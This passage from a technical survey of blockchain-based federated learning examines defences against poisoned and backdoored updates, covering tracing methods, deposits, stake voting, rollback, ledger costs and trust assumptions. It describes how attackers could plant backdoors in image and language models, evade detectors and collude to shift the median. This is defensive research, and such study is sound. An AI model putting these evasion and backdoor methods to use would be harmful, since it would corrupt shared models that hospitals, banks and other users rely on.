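García-Márquez and colleagues describe a miner as under attack when its pool contains a malicious client, but the miner still applies the aggregation rule honestly. A malicious miner could skip Krum and submit any model it liked. Other miners would check only how the model performs on the test data, and a backdoored model can pass that check. To verify that the miner had applied Krum, they would also need to read its clients' updates and repeat the calculation. Blanchard and colleagues assumed a reliable server when they designed Krum, and in these systems each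 pool's miner takes that server's place.

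## Tracing, penalising and undoing a poisoned update

Every defence described so far can miss a backdoor, and people may discover it only after training has ended. If the updates still exist, investigators can use the record to look for the client responsible. The group can then take that client's deposit and return to an earlier model.

### Tracing a backdoor to its sender

*BlockFLA* includes a method for finding the client behind a trojan, a backdoor that a pattern of pixels triggers. The investigator must already have the backdoored model and know the trigger, the class of images it affects and the label the attacker wants. The method also needs every client's logged updates, and works as follows:

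1. Take clean test images of the affected class, add the trigger and give them the attacker's label.
2. Replay the training from the logs, one round at a time.
3. After each round, measure the global model's loss on these images. If the loss has fallen, the model has moved towards the backdoor.
4. For each round in which the loss fell, find the parameters that matter most to the backdoor. This step uses Fisher information, which estimates how sensitive the model's predictions are to each parameter.
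5. Measure how much each client's update changed those parameters.
6. Average these measurements over the rounds and rank the clients. The highest-ranked clients are the suspects.

The score for client $k$ is

$$S_k = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{t \in R} \sqrt{\sum_{i \in T_t} \left(\Delta_{t,i}^k\right)^2}$$

Here $R$ is the set of rounds in which the backdoor loss fell, $T_t$ is the set of most important parameters in round $t$, and $\Delta_{t,i}^k$ is the client's change to parameter $i$. The tests used the top 1,000 of about 1.2 million parameters. The attackers put a plus sign on CIFAR-10 pictures of dogs and labelled them as horses.

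| Clients | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10, one malicious | IID | The attacker ranked first by a clear margin |
| 10, one malicious | Non-IID | The attacker ranked first, with 0.78 against 0.67 for the next client |
| 100, ten malicious | IID | The attackers took the top ten places |
| 100, ten malicious | Non-IID | Four of the top five were attackers, and the next five were all honest |

In the last test, which is the closest to real federated learning, the method would have been too inaccurate to use as a basis for punishment. Penalising the top ten clients would have punished six honest ones and missed six attackers.

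The score also ignores direction, so an honest client that strongly counteracted the backdoor could be mistaken for an attacker. The attackers in these tests did not try to avoid detection. An attacker who knew the method could make smaller changes over more rounds.

The method does not work when clients send only the sign of each change, as they do under signSGD, the other aggregation rule that BlockFLA supports. Every entry is then +1 or −1, so every client's change to the 1,000 parameters has the same length, √1000 (about 31.6). *BlockFLA* leaves a detector for this case to future work and suggests that more images with the trigger might help. DBFL also counts signs when it aggregates updates, but its clients send full values, so an investigator could still try the method there.

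A server that kept signed updates could run the same calculation without a blockchain. BlockFLA's public hashes only add proof that the logged updates are the originals.

### Deposits and accusations

Each BlockFLA worker pays a deposit into the public contract before training. Any worker can accuse another. If the accused worker's logged update does not match its public hash, the accused loses its deposit. If the hashes match, the accuser can download the logs and run the detector. If the accusation is confirmed, the accused worker's deposit goes to the other workers. If it fails, the accuser loses its own deposit.

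This rule discourages frivolous accusations but also makes correct ones risky when the detector is unreliable. In the test with 100 clients and non-IID data, accusations against six of the ten attackers would probably have failed.

Another weakness is that BlockFLA returns the deposits once the model has converged, although it aims to punish attackers even if someone finds the backdoor after training. If the backdoor were found after the refund, there would be nothing to confiscate unless the contract held the deposits for longer.

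### Putting tokens behind a vote

The system in *Defending Against Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning with Blockchain* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2023) instead penalises clients during training. In each round, a smart contract holds tokens from two randomly chosen groups, proposers and voters. Proposers train the model and send updates, and voters test the average of those updates on their own data. A voter approves the new model if its score is at least 95% of the previous round's score. If most voters approve, the model becomes official. Otherwise, the system discards the whole round.

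The contract then redistributes the tokens:

- If the vote rejects the model, every proposer loses its stake to a pool.
- If the vote approves it, the proposers share whatever is in that pool.
- Voters in the minority lose their stakes to the majority.
- A client that can no longer afford a stake leaves the system permanently.

The experiments used 50 clients with 64 tokens each. In each round, five clients acted as proposers and the other 45 voted. Malicious clients trained on wrong labels while keeping their models close to the previous global model. The two tasks were predicting whether borrowers would repay loans and recognising diseases in non-IID chest X-ray data. The table gives accuracy for the loan task and AUC for the X-ray task, averaged over five runs.

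| Malicious clients | Loans, plain averaging | Loans, votes and stakes | X-rays, plain averaging | X-rays, votes and stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.5% | – | 0.695 | – |
| 10% | 96.3% | 96.5% | 0.677 | 0.683 |
| 20% | 94.6% | 96.9% | 0.640 | 0.688 |
| 30% | 80.1% | 95.2% | 0.594 | 0.676 |
| 40% | 70.9% | 95.5% | 0.483 | 0.673 |

The system made little difference when 10% of clients were malicious but prevented most of the damage when 30% or 40% were. Discarding bad rounds probably helped more than the penalties did. When Dong and colleagues varied the proposers' stake from 2 to 32 tokens, attackers ran out of tokens at different speeds, but final accuracy hardly changed. An ordinary server could also collect the votes and discard the same rounds.

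Penalising all the proposers together harms honest clients. With 40% of clients malicious, an honest proposer shares its round with at least one attacker about 89% of the time. At a stake of 32 tokens, two rejected rounds would use up the proposer's initial 64 tokens. Dong and colleagues found that high stakes shortened honest clients' survival when many clients were malicious.

The vote can also react slowly. In one run with few attackers, the first rejection came around round 32. The 95% limit is relative to the previous round's accuracy, so an attacker could lower accuracy step by step, from 90% to 85.5% and then to 81.2%, without crossing it.

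### The argument that lying does not pay

Dong and colleagues argue that rational clients will vote honestly. Let $r$ be the malicious share of the voters and $\gamma$ the stake. If $r$ is below one half, malicious voters lose and each forfeits $\gamma$. If it is above one half, they win and divide the honest voters' stakes, so each gains $\gamma(1-r)/r$. Averaging over all values of $r$ gives

$$-\int_0^{0.5} \gamma\,dr + \int_{0.5}^{1} \frac{1-r}{r}\,\gamma\,dr = (\ln 2 - 1)\,\gamma \approx -0.31\,\gamma$$

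A dishonest vote therefore loses about 31% of the stake on average. In a simulation with honest proposers, malicious voters ran out of tokens within about 40 rounds. Based on this result, the main experiments had malicious clients vote honestly, so they did not test false votes and poisoned updates together.

The calculation treats every value of $r$ as equally likely. Attackers who knew they held a majority in a given round would profit from lying. If they are always a minority, as the paper assumes elsewhere, they lose their full stake by lying.

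The contract also rewards voters for agreeing with the majority, even when the majority is wrong. Since most rounds passed in the experiments, a voter could approve every round without running a test and usually keep its stake.

A backdoor attacker avoids the penalty because honest voters test the new model on clean data and approve it. The attacker can then share in the proposers' reward, and any accomplices among the voters do not have to lie.

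### When cheating pays

Suppose a successful backdoor is worth $G$ to the attacker, who has paid a deposit of $D$. Let $p$ be the probability that someone discovers the backdoor and traces it to the attacker while the contract still holds the deposit. If the attacker keeps the gain even when caught, the expected profit is

$$G - pD$$

Cheating pays if $G > pD$, so the deposit must exceed $G/p$ to deter it.

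For example, suppose there is a 25% chance that someone discovers the backdoor and its trigger in time, and that tracing then succeeds 40% of the time, as in BlockFLA's hardest test. Then $p$ is 0.1, and the expected penalty on a deposit of 100 is only 10. If the backdoor is worth 1,000 to the attacker, the deposit would have to exceed 10,000. Even if discovery always came early enough to prevent any gain, the expected gain would fall only to 750, and the deposit would still have to exceed 7,500.

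Honest clients must pay the same deposit and could lose it if wrongly accused. In BlockFLA's hardest test, six of the 90 honest clients were among the top ten suspects. With the same 25% chance of an investigation, an honest client would have a 1.7% chance of losing 10,000, an expected loss of about 167. Joining would be worthwhile only if rewards at least covered that loss.

The argument fails for an attacker whose gain lies outside the system. A criminal who plants a backdoor in a bank's fraud detector might steal millions, while a client in the experiments by Dong and colleagues started with only 64 tokens to lose. A competitor or a hostile government might simply want the model to fail. The contract has no way to measure what the backdoor is worth to such attackers, so its designers do not know how large $D$ must be. If the attacker has stolen an honest client's key, the deposit at risk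 belongs to that client.

Deposits work better against clients that cheat to collect the system's own rewards, because the designers know the possible gain. If a client can earn 10 tokens by submitting an untrained model and the system catches half of such attempts, a deposit of more than 20 tokens makes cheating unprofitable.

### Paid open training of language models

Since 2025, several projects have paid strangers in tokens to help train language models. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, describe a run by the Templar project on Bittensor, a blockchain that pays people for computing work. Anyone could help train the 1.2-billion-parameter model. Validators scored updates by how much they reduced the model's loss on random text, and participants with higher scores earned more. The system also scaled all updates to the same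 length, so nobody could take over the model by sending a very large one.

Each round combined updates from the 15 highest-scoring participants, but validators could measure the loss for only five, so at least ten updates were included because of their senders' earlier scores. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the scoring may fail to detect some malicious participants. They simulated a participant that had fallen three steps behind and one that trained on twice as much data, but they did not simulate poisoning.

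Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) report in *Covenant-72B* that the same group later trained a much larger model with at least 70 participants. They give benchmark scores and participation figures but no test with deliberately poisoned updates. They also note that Psyche, another large project, restricted its 40-billion-parameter run to approved participants.

Another Bittensor project did simulate malicious participants. *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues, 2025) modelled 25 participants who each handled part of a network. The simulation assumed that a malicious participant would raise the loss by 10%, and such participants stood out. That assumption does not hold for a backdoor that leaves the loss on ordinary inputs unchanged. The system's first release did not include the detector.

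The evidence on incentives is also discouraging. *Bittensor Protocol* (2025) reports that stake predicts rewards on Bittensor far better than performance does. *MAGNET* (2026) describes a training network with working code for confiscating stakes, but its developers had not yet tested the code against hostile participants on a public network.

Laboratory tests show why payment for good scores may not deter poisoning. *Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) studied language models that learn from answers shared by several participants, a quarter of whom were malicious. Automatic scoring checked the format and the final result, so an answer with unwanted content elsewhere could still earn full marks. In one attack, honest participants' models picked up the unwanted content in almost all their answers within 40 training steps. Filters that examined the whole answer stopped every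 attack except one that made answers needlessly long. The experiment had no token payments, but a network that paid according to the automatic scores would have paid the attacker.

### Why deleting the update is not enough

In the worked example with ten clients, an attacker moved a parameter from 0.50 to 0.80 in one round. Suppose the attacker then leaves, and in each later round the honest clients move the parameter a fifth of the remaining distance back to 0.50. It reaches 0.74 after one round and about 0.69 after two.

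| Response after two more rounds | Parameter |
|---|---|
| Delete the poisoned update from the record | 0.69 |
| Subtract the attacker's change of 0.30 | 0.39 |
| Restore the model from before the attack | 0.50 |

Deleting the record of a poisoned update does not remove its effect on the model. Subtracting the attacker's change removes too much, because honest clients' later updates have already undone part of it. The clients computed those updates from the poisoned model, so the group cannot simply reapply them to a clean one either. The group must instead restore a model from before the attack, exclude the attacker and train again from there.

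Further training on clean data does not reliably remove a backdoor. *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues, 2026) studied a small language model that several participants fine-tuned together, each holding some of its layers. One participant planted a backdoor that worked on 94% of harmful test prompts. After additional safety training, it still worked on more than 60%.

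Rolling back requires a complete copy of the earlier model, known as a checkpoint, or all the data needed to rebuild it; a hash on the ledger is not enough. Tracing also requires the individual updates from each round, because a checkpoint contains only their combined effect. A new block can record the older model as the current one, so the chain does not have to be reversed.

The group also has to know when the attack began. If a backdoor entered in round 40 and nobody noticed until round 100, restoring the model from round 90 would restore the backdoor too. The group would have to return to round 39 and repeat 61 rounds. Mistakes in tracing also carry over into retraining. If the clients in BlockFLA's hardest test retrained without the top ten suspects, six attackers would still be taking part.

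### Rollback in Leash-FL

*Lightweight ECC-Based Self-Healing Federated Learning Framework for Secure IIoT Networks* describes Leash-FL, which automates rollback for networks of industrial devices. Gateways near the devices check each update's signature and compare the update's direction with the median of all updates. They reject suspicious updates or reduce their weight, then send all but the rejected updates to a cloud server for averaging. The server saves each new global model as a signed checkpoint and keeps a fixed number of recent ones. The gateways also run a permissioned blockchain that stores hashes of the updates, the decision on each one and a record of every rollback.

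The server checks for a sudden fall in accuracy, a rise in rejected updates or unusual differences between updates. When it finds a problem, it can return to a trusted checkpoint or repeat the averaging with stricter limits. It also replaces the affected devices' keys and temporary identities.

Accuracy stayed at or above 85% even with half the clients malicious. Backdoor accuracy was 12% when 30% of clients were malicious and 18% when 50% were. It fell below 5% within three rounds of a rollback. Restoring a completely clean checkpoint should have removed the backdoor at once, so the gradual fall suggests that the checkpoint still contained part of it or that the attackers were still active.

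Leash-FL's result with 50% malicious clients is surprising, because the median failed completely at that proportion in the hospital experiment by Tertulino and colleagues. Leash-FL's attackers may have been less coordinated, since the tests included random noise as well as wrong labels and backdoors.

The paper also switched off parts of the system to measure their effects. With 30% malicious clients, results were as follows:

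| | With screening | Without screening |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | About 85% | Below 70% |
| Backdoor accuracy before rollback | About 15% | Above 40% |

After a backdoor attack, accuracy recovered in three or four rounds with rollback, whereas without it accuracy remained low for more than 15 rounds and backdoor accuracy stayed above 25%.

None of these tests removed the blockchain. The gateways do the screening and the cloud server restores the checkpoints, so both would work with an ordinary database, and the chain probably contributes little to the accuracy. Its benefit is that the server's operator cannot secretly replace a checkpoint or hide a rollback. The comparison with rival blockchain systems does not show the chain's effect on accuracy either, because the paper took their results from earlier publications instead of running them under the same attacks.

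Rollback also depends on detecting the attack in time. If a backdoored update resembles honest ones and leaves clean accuracy unchanged, the server might not detect it. The server would then keep saving backdoored checkpoints and discarding older ones until it had no clean model left to restore.

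## What the ledger costs in computation, traffic, storage and fees

Tracing a poisoned update or rolling back a model requires keeping old data. VBFL and DBFL store the updates in the blocks, so every node keeps every update. This makes the record easy to check but takes far more storage and traffic than an ordinary server needs.

### Blocks that hold the updates

The network in the tracing tests of *BlockFLA* had about 1.2 million parameters. At four bytes per parameter, and with ten clients as in DBFL's experiments, the storage adds up as follows:

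| Data | Size |
|---|---|
| One update | 4.8 MB |
| One block with ten updates | 48 MB |
| 100 blocks on one node | 4.8 GB |
| 100 blocks on all ten nodes | 48 GB |

A server could delete each round's updates after averaging them and keep only the current 4.8 MB model. Signatures take up little space by comparison, since even the 3,309-byte quantum-resistant signature that Commey and Crosby tested is less than 0.1% of the size of one update.

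Blockchain traffic grows faster than the number of clients. With a server, each client uploads one model and downloads one, so ten clients transfer 96 MB per round. With a blockchain, ten nodes that each download a 48 MB block transfer 480 MB. With 100 clients, the server's total rises to 960 MB and the blockchain's to 48 GB, because ten times as many nodes each download a block ten times as large.

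Large models may not fit in a block. Wu, Zhu and Hu (2024), in *A Blockchain System for Clustered Federated Learning with Peer-to-Peer Knowledge Transfer*, give 64 MB as the regular block limit in Hyperledger Fabric. A block of that size would hold 13 updates of 4.8 MB each. They put one update of VGGNet, an image-recognition network, at 528 MB.

Storage caused problems even in VBFL's small experiments. With 12 updates in each block, 100 rounds of a 1.2-million-parameter model would take up 5.8 GB. According to the instructions for the VBFL code, a graphics processor with less than 16 GB of memory may run out.

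### The work in one VBFL round

With 12 workers, five validators and three miners, each VBFL round requires 60 model evaluations, because every validator tests every update. Each validator also trains its own model for one epoch and tests it, adding five epochs of training and five evaluations.

The workers train for 60 epochs in total, so the validators add only about 8% to the training. Testing takes more computation, because each device trained on 3,000 images but tested models on all 10,000 MNIST test images. As a rule of thumb, training on an image takes about three times as much computation as classifying it. A validator's work in one round therefore equals classifying 13 × 10,000 + 3 × 3,000 = 139,000 images, compared with 5 × 3 × 3,000 = 45,000 for a worker's training. Validators do about three times as much computing as workers but earn far less stake. A smaller test set would reduce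 the work but make the accuracy estimates less precise.

A server with suitable data could apply the same filter with 13 evaluations and one epoch of training. VBFL needs five times as much computation because each of its five validators runs the filter, which lets honest validators outvote a dishonest one.

VBFL's messages also carry many copies of each update. If every message arrives and each block contains one copy of each update, a round involves the following transfers:

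| Transfer | Copies of an update |
|---|---|
| Each worker to one validator | 12 |
| That validator to the other four | 48 |
| Validators to their miners, with votes | 60 |
| Miners to the other two miners, with votes | 120 |
| Candidate blocks between miners | 72 |
| Winning block to the other 17 devices | 204 |
| Total | 516 |

At 4.8 MB each, these copies come to about 2.5 GB per round. Ordinary federated learning with 20 devices would need 40 copies, or 192 MB. Some of VBFL's traffic is avoidable, since each miner receives every update five times, once with each validator's vote. Validators could send a hash with each vote instead of the update, as long as each miner received the full update once.

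These are calculations because VBFL's experiments ran on a single machine and did not measure network delay. Chen and colleagues describe their stake rule as more communication-efficient than proof of work because it produces blocks faster, but they give no timings. DBFL's published results, also from a simulation, include no delays or fees.

### Measured speed on private chains

*BlockFLA* reports how long it takes to put whole updates on a private chain. The tests ran Hyperledger Fabric on cloud machines with 48 virtual processors and a 10-gigabit-per-second network connection. They timed single rounds with models of up to about 300 million parameters (1.2 GB). The paper does not give the number of workers in these tests.

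Workers had to upload each update in small batches. Uploading a full update took 25 minutes when one contract received the batches in sequence, and less than a minute and a half when 48 contracts worked in parallel. Setting up the 48 contracts took about eight and a half minutes. Averaging the updates took less than ten seconds. The network connection alone could carry 1.2 GB in about one second, so the blockchain software accounted for nearly all of the upload time.

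A private Ethereum network was much slower than Fabric. Uploading the 300 million parameters took more than 1,300 seconds, versus 64 seconds on Fabric in the same comparison, and averaging took about 450 seconds.

Keeping the models off the chain avoids most of this delay. Wu and colleagues built FedChain, a system on Fabric that records only each model's identifier, owner and hash. They tested it with up to 25 clients and the VGG16 model. Delay grew in proportion to the number of clients in BlockFL and BFLC, two older systems that put whole updates on the chain. FedChain also slowed down as clients joined, but not enough to create a bottleneck.

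FedChain's performance peaked when about 200 transactions arrived per second, and delays increased sharply above that rate. A round in which 25 clients each record one hash stays far below it. However, FedChain ran on a single physical server, so the tests did not include the delays of a network spread over several hospitals or cities.

### Comparison with a central server

Wu and colleagues also compared total training times using ten clients. ScaleSFL, a blockchain system that trains by federated averaging, took between 2% and 13% longer on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 than federated averaging on a server. FedChain took 1% longer on CIFAR-10 with IID data but 17% less time when clients' data differed most. The saving came from grouping similar clients so that they waited less for each other, and a server could group clients too. Without the grouping, FedChain took 41.2 minutes with the non-IID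 data, compared with 42.4 for the server.

These results suggest that a private chain with few clients adds little to training time if the models are kept off the chain. They exclude the overhead of filtering out poisoned updates, because Wu and colleagues assumed that clients follow the protocol and left poisoning and backdoors to future work.

Nguyen and colleagues included a filter in their comparison and found that FedBlock's rounds were at least three times faster than those of FedGrad on a server. FedBlock's verifiers made 15 × 7 = 105 client checks per round, whereas the server checked each of the 30 clients once. FedBlock was faster despite making 3.5 times as many checks because its verifiers worked in parallel. A server operator could also divide the checks among several machines. FedBlock's experiments did not run on a real blockchain, which would have added delays.

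FedBlock saves traffic by having verifiers download only the changes to a model's last layer. For a layer that turns 512 features into scores for ten classes, this is about 21 KB instead of several megabytes. But a verifier cannot check these changes alone against the hash of the whole model. The client would have to publish a separate hash for the last layer, or an attacker could show verifiers a harmless last layer and submit a different one for averaging.

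### Fees on Ethereum

Ethereum uses units called gas to measure the computation and storage that a transaction requires. The user pays for each unit in ether, the network's currency. *FLock* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) used prices from October 2024, when a unit of gas cost six billionths of an ether and one ether cost $2,315.80. At those prices, 100,000 gas cost $1.39. Both prices fluctuate, so gas is a better basis than dollars for comparing designs.

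Storing whole updates in a contract would be prohibitively expensive. Ethereum charges about 20,000 gas to store a new 32-byte value. A 4.8 MB update consists of 150,000 such values, so storing it would take 3 billion gas, or about $42,000. Filling FedBlock's 30-model queue with updates this size would cost about $1.25 million. Nguyen and colleagues recognise that fees and storage are a concern but report no fees.

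Recording hashes is much cheaper. In the *BlockFLA* tests on the public Ropsten test network, a client's first hash used about 95,000 gas and each later one about 25,000. The network took 35 to 75 seconds to confirm each hash.

Commey and Crosby report a much higher figure for PQS-BFL, in which each client submits a hash and a quantum-resistant signature. Each update used 1.72 million gas and took 4.8 seconds on average in tests with 3 to 30 clients. The cryptography accounted for about 0.01–0.02% of the transaction time. These figures come from a simulated chain, so they are less reliable than measurements on a public network.

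The table gives the estimated cost of a 100-round run with ten clients at October 2024 prices. It also includes FedSecure-Chain, which records one hash per round, and FLock, which uses a state channel. Both designs are described below.

| Design | What goes on the chain | Gas | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlockFLA | One hash per client per round | 25.7 million | $357 |
| FedSecure-Chain | One hash per round | 9.4 million | $131 |
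| PQS-BFL | One hash and signature per client per round | 1.72 billion | $23,900 |
| FLock, seven aggregators | Opening and closing of a channel | 0.23 million | $3.17 |

The estimates cover only the records listed. Deposits, penalties and rewards would require further transactions.

### One hash per round

*A robust and verifiable federated learning framework for preventing data poisonous threats* (Alruwaili and Moulahi, 2026) describes FedSecure-Chain, a system for hospitals. A central server filters the clients' updates and combines those that remain. It also hashes each update together with the round number and the client's identity, computes a single Merkle root from the hashes, and records the root on Sepolia, another Ethereum test network. The public record therefore grows by 32 bytes per round, regardless of the number of clients or the size of the model. A private Fabric chain stores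 the clients' trust scores.

The experiments were small, with ten simulated clients, ten rounds and a model of about 15,000 parameters trained on breast tumour records. The reported fees are inconsistent. The method description gives a fee of $0.05 per round, but in the results, four transactions cost $15.11, or $3.78 each. Alruwaili and Moulahi divide this total by the ten rounds and report $1.51 per round. Since the design requires one transaction per round, the correct figure at their prices is $3.78.

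The reported delay of about 100 milliseconds is also misleading. Ethereum adds a block only every 12 seconds, so this is probably the time needed to submit a transaction, not to confirm it. The filter's results call for even more caution, because the paper states that attack success rates "were adjusted to scientifically realistic values".

### When the updates disappear

Systems that keep updates off the chain have a data-availability problem. They depend on someone to store the files and supply them when asked, because the hash on the chain cannot restore a lost file.

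The problem is worse when each client stores its own updates, as FedBlock allows, because an attacker has a reason to delete the evidence. Missing files from honest clients are also a problem, since BlockFLA's tracing method compares all the clients. In BlockFLA's largest test, ten clients took part in each of 200 rounds, so the logs for a 1.2-million-parameter model would take up 9.6 GB. Someone has to keep these logs for as long as a backdoor might still be discovered.

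In FedChain, clients that download a model keep a copy and can supply it to others. Wu and colleagues found that additional copies let the system answer more requests, but that going beyond about 12 copies among 25 clients added little benefit. They recommend copying a model to no more than half of the clients.

If each node is offline 10% of the time, independently of the others, an update stored on one node is unavailable 10% of the time, and one stored on three nodes is unavailable 0.1% of the time. Storing three copies of every update in the earlier example would take 14.4 GB across the network, compared with 48 GB if all ten nodes stored every update.

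This calculation does not apply if the attacker controls all three nodes. FedChain also copies only the models that other clients request, so some updates may have no copies. A safer rule would be to accept an update only after several randomly chosen nodes confirm that they hold it.

### State channels

A state channel moves most transactions off the chain. Its members deposit money in a contract and then exchange signed messages directly. Each message updates the agreed state, such as the current model and the rewards owed. When the members finish, they submit the final state to the contract, which pays them. If someone submits an outdated state, another member can dispute it by presenting a newer one with the required signatures.

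FLock, which is unrelated to the token-voting system of the same name by Dong and colleagues, uses such a channel for aggregation. Opening and closing the channel took 227,815 gas with seven aggregators and 558,904 with 37. At the stated prices, these amounts cost $3.17 and $7.77, although the paper gives $4.14 for seven aggregators. The fee does not depend on the number of training rounds, which is why FLock is so cheap in the table above.

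FLock's heaviest computation and traffic occur off the chain. To keep updates private, each client splits its update into secret shares, which reveal nothing unless enough aggregators combine them. The aggregators then jointly compute which updates agree with the majority, without seeing any individual update. With 25 aggregators, 100 clients and a model of 273,000 parameters, one aggregation took about two minutes and 5.8 GB of traffic on a simulated wide-area network. Sending the 100 updates unprotected to a server would take about 110 MB. Most of the extra traffic comes from the privacy protection and is unrelated to the ledger.

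Chen and colleagues compare FLock with FLOD, which runs a similar filter on two servers without a blockchain. With 100 clients, FLock took 43 seconds using seven aggregators, while FLOD took 406 seconds plus 1,917 seconds of preparation. The comparison is probably unfair to FLOD, which ran the neural network ResNet-18 while FLock ran ResNet-20. The standard ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters, roughly 40 times as many as ResNet-20, although the paper describes ResNet-20 as the heavier model.

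State channels leave no public record of each round. Outsiders see only a channel's opening and closing, and later checks depend on members having kept their messages. Members also have to stay online, or appoint someone to watch the chain, so they can dispute a false final state in time.

### Smaller committees and smaller updates

Having fewer nodes check each update or agree on each block also reduces overhead. In the type of consensus FedChain uses, the number of messages grows with the square of the number of nodes, so 25 nodes exchange about 13 times as many as seven. In FLock, agreement took 0.6 seconds with seven aggregators and 13.4 seconds with 37. But smaller committees tolerate fewer faulty members, only two in a committee of seven compared with 12 in one of 37.

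Compression makes the updates themselves smaller. If clients send only the sign of each change, each change takes one bit instead of 32, and the 4.8 MB update shrinks to 150 KB. A node's storage for 100 rounds with ten clients then falls from 4.8 GB to 150 MB. In the *BlockFLA* tests with 16 parallel contracts, uploading 300 million signs took 12 seconds, against 163 for full values.

Sending only signs also stops an attacker from gaining influence by multiplying its update by ten, because the signs stay the same. But it discards the size of each change, which BlockFLA's tracing method and DBFL's aggregation both need.

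## What must be trusted and what has not been tested

The resources needed to store every update on every node are justified only if participants then have to trust one another less. Most designs replace trust in one server with trust in several other parties, such as miners, validators and whoever admits new members. Few published experiments test whether the system still works when that trust is misplaced.

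### What each design assumes

*A Blockchain-Based Federated-Learning Framework for Defense against Backdoor Attacks* treats DBFL's chain as trusted infrastructure and ignores attacks on it. Li, Qin and Luo assume that powerful devices maintain the chain and that most of them are reliable. But they designed their scoring rule to keep out miners who put false updates into a block, which is itself an attack on the chain.

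Papers still commonly assume that the blockchain is reliable. *DICE* (Lin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a customer pays strangers to adapt a large pretrained model. It treats both the blockchain and the off-chain file store as reliable, as do six earlier works it cites, so its analysis leaves out forks, isolated nodes and lost files. *DICE* also trusts the customer, who supplies the data for judging updates, on the grounds that customers have no reason to sabotage a model they are paying for. That argument would not work for a group of hospitals that share a model but don't trust any one member to supply that data.

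*PenTiDef* (Phan, Nghi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which industrial sites jointly train a network attack detector. The table compares its assumptions with those of the main earlier designs.

| Design | Who must be honest | Who admits participants | What judges the updates | Attacks on the chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VBFL | More than half of each round's validators | Fixed group in the main test; otherwise any device can register | Validators' private data | Dishonest miners considered; forks not tested |
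| DBFL | The chain, and at least seven of ten clients | Permissioned, but procedure not described | Agreement on direction; a shared set of digits ranks the miners | Ignored |
| BlockFLA | At least 51% of the private chain | One organisation | No data during training | Covered only by the 51% assumption |
| FedBlock | Nearly all verifiers, unless only trusted clients may verify | Fixed group in the tests | Changes to the last layer | Not tested |
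| BFLC | More than half of the committee | Permissioned chain | Committee members' private data | Dishonest committee members tested |
| Krum Federated Chain | The miners, and enough clients in at least one pool | Fixed group in the tests | Distances between updates, then shared test images | Not tested |
| PoCQ | Most of the updates a validator compares, and most validators by reputation | Fixed group in the tests | Size and direction compared with other updates | False votes tested |
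| DICE | The customer, the chain and the file store | Anyone who registers; validators pay a deposit | The customer's data | Ignored |
| PenTiDef | More than half of the clients, and the organisations that run the chain | Each organisation's certificate authority | Similarity to the previous global model | Only speed tested |

Honest validators also have to do their own work. A validator who copies another's verdict saves computing time and earns the same reward, but several votes may then depend on one test. In DICE, validators therefore first publish hashes of their results and reveal the results only after they have agreed on a hash.

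Attackers might also halt training in DICE by not responding, without sending a bad update. If a step exceeds its time limit, any active participant can make the contract end the task. The customer then decides whether to restart or keep the unfinished model.

### Honest blocks and honest updates

Consensus requires enough honest nodes, or enough honest stake, for everyone to accept the same valid block. An aggregation rule such as the median requires enough honest updates inside that block. These conditions can apply to different groups. PenTiDef's experiments had 20 clients, while three organisations ran the chain on six nodes. If 12 of the clients were malicious, the three organisations would record a poisoned model even if they were all honest. The organisations could also collude to record a model that no client had helped to train, even if all the clients were honest.

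Even if the same devices train and mine, a minority can defeat both protections. Suppose seven honest devices send 0.50 for a parameter and three colluding devices send 0.80. The median of all ten values is 0.50. If a colluder assembles the winning block and leaves out five honest updates, the block contains two values of 0.50 and three of 0.80. The median is now 0.80, and every node that follows the rules adopts it.

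Colluders would soon get this opportunity in a system like DBFL, which had two miners among ten participants in its experiments. If miners were selected at random, three colluders would hold both mining positions in about 7% of rounds, and one of them would then win regardless of the scoring rule.

A minimum number of updates per block would prevent this attack. If $f$ clients are malicious, a block with at least $2f+1$ updates always has an honest majority. But malicious clients can refuse to send anything, so a system with $n$ clients cannot insist on more than $n-f$ updates without risking a standstill. Both limits can hold only if

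$$n - f \ge 2f + 1, \quad\text{or}\quad n \ge 3f + 1$$

With ten clients and three attackers, the minimum would be seven updates, at least four of them honest. With four attackers, no minimum works, even though the median of all ten updates would still be honest. A dishonest miner therefore lowers the share of malicious clients that the median can withstand from just under half to just under one third. DBFL's published rules set no minimum.

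*ZK-HybridFL* (2026) does analyse collusion, and requires honest members to hold more than two thirds of the stake in its committee. It also uses zero-knowledge proofs, which let a client prove that it carried out a computation correctly without revealing its data. These proofs can expose clients who skip the training, but they do not show whether a client used legitimate or corrupted data, as *PoCQ* points out about a similar system.

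Coordination among attackers matters as well as their number. In PoCQ's stress test, the number of malicious nodes rose from four to 11 out of 20. When each added independent random noise, the system still rejected almost all of their updates, and accuracy fell only from 77.2% to 73.1%. Reversed updates defeated PoCQ once half the nodes sent them. They push the model in the same direction and can shift the median, whereas independent noise varies in direction from node to node.

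### Privacy protection hides what filters need

Updates can reveal private data. Phan and colleagues describe attacks that determine whether a particular record was in a client's training data, and others that reconstruct training examples and their labels. A validator that reads a hospital's update could use such an attack to learn about the hospital's patients. VBFL and DBFL increase this risk because every node keeps every update, so someone could use attacks developed later on updates in old blocks.

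Secure aggregation prevents this by hiding the individual updates. Suppose two clients have the values 0.50 and 0.80 and secretly agree on the random number 7. The first adds it and sends 7.50, while the second subtracts it and sends −6.20. The server gets the correct total of 1.30 but learns neither value. It also cannot tell that 0.80 was unusual, so it cannot apply the median, Krum or the robust learning rate. *SRFed* (Lu, 2026) describes the same conflict between robust aggregation rules, which need to read the updates, and private training, which is supposed to hide them.

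DBFL adds noise to each update to reduce the leakage. A smaller noise variance gives less protection, but the DBFL paper, which uses the symbol ε for the variance, describes the smallest value it tested, 0.001, as the strongest privacy protection. The mistake may come from differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much anyone can learn about a single record. There, ε usually stands for the privacy budget, and a smaller budget means stronger protection. Li, Qin and Luo do not calculate that budget, so it is unclear how much privacy their noise provides.

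### Noise, protected hardware and encryption

PenTiDef also adds noise before filtering:

1. Each client trains its model and adds Gaussian noise. It picks the noise's standard deviation, σ, at random between 0 and 0.2.
2. It stores the noisy model off the chain and records a hash on a permissioned chain.
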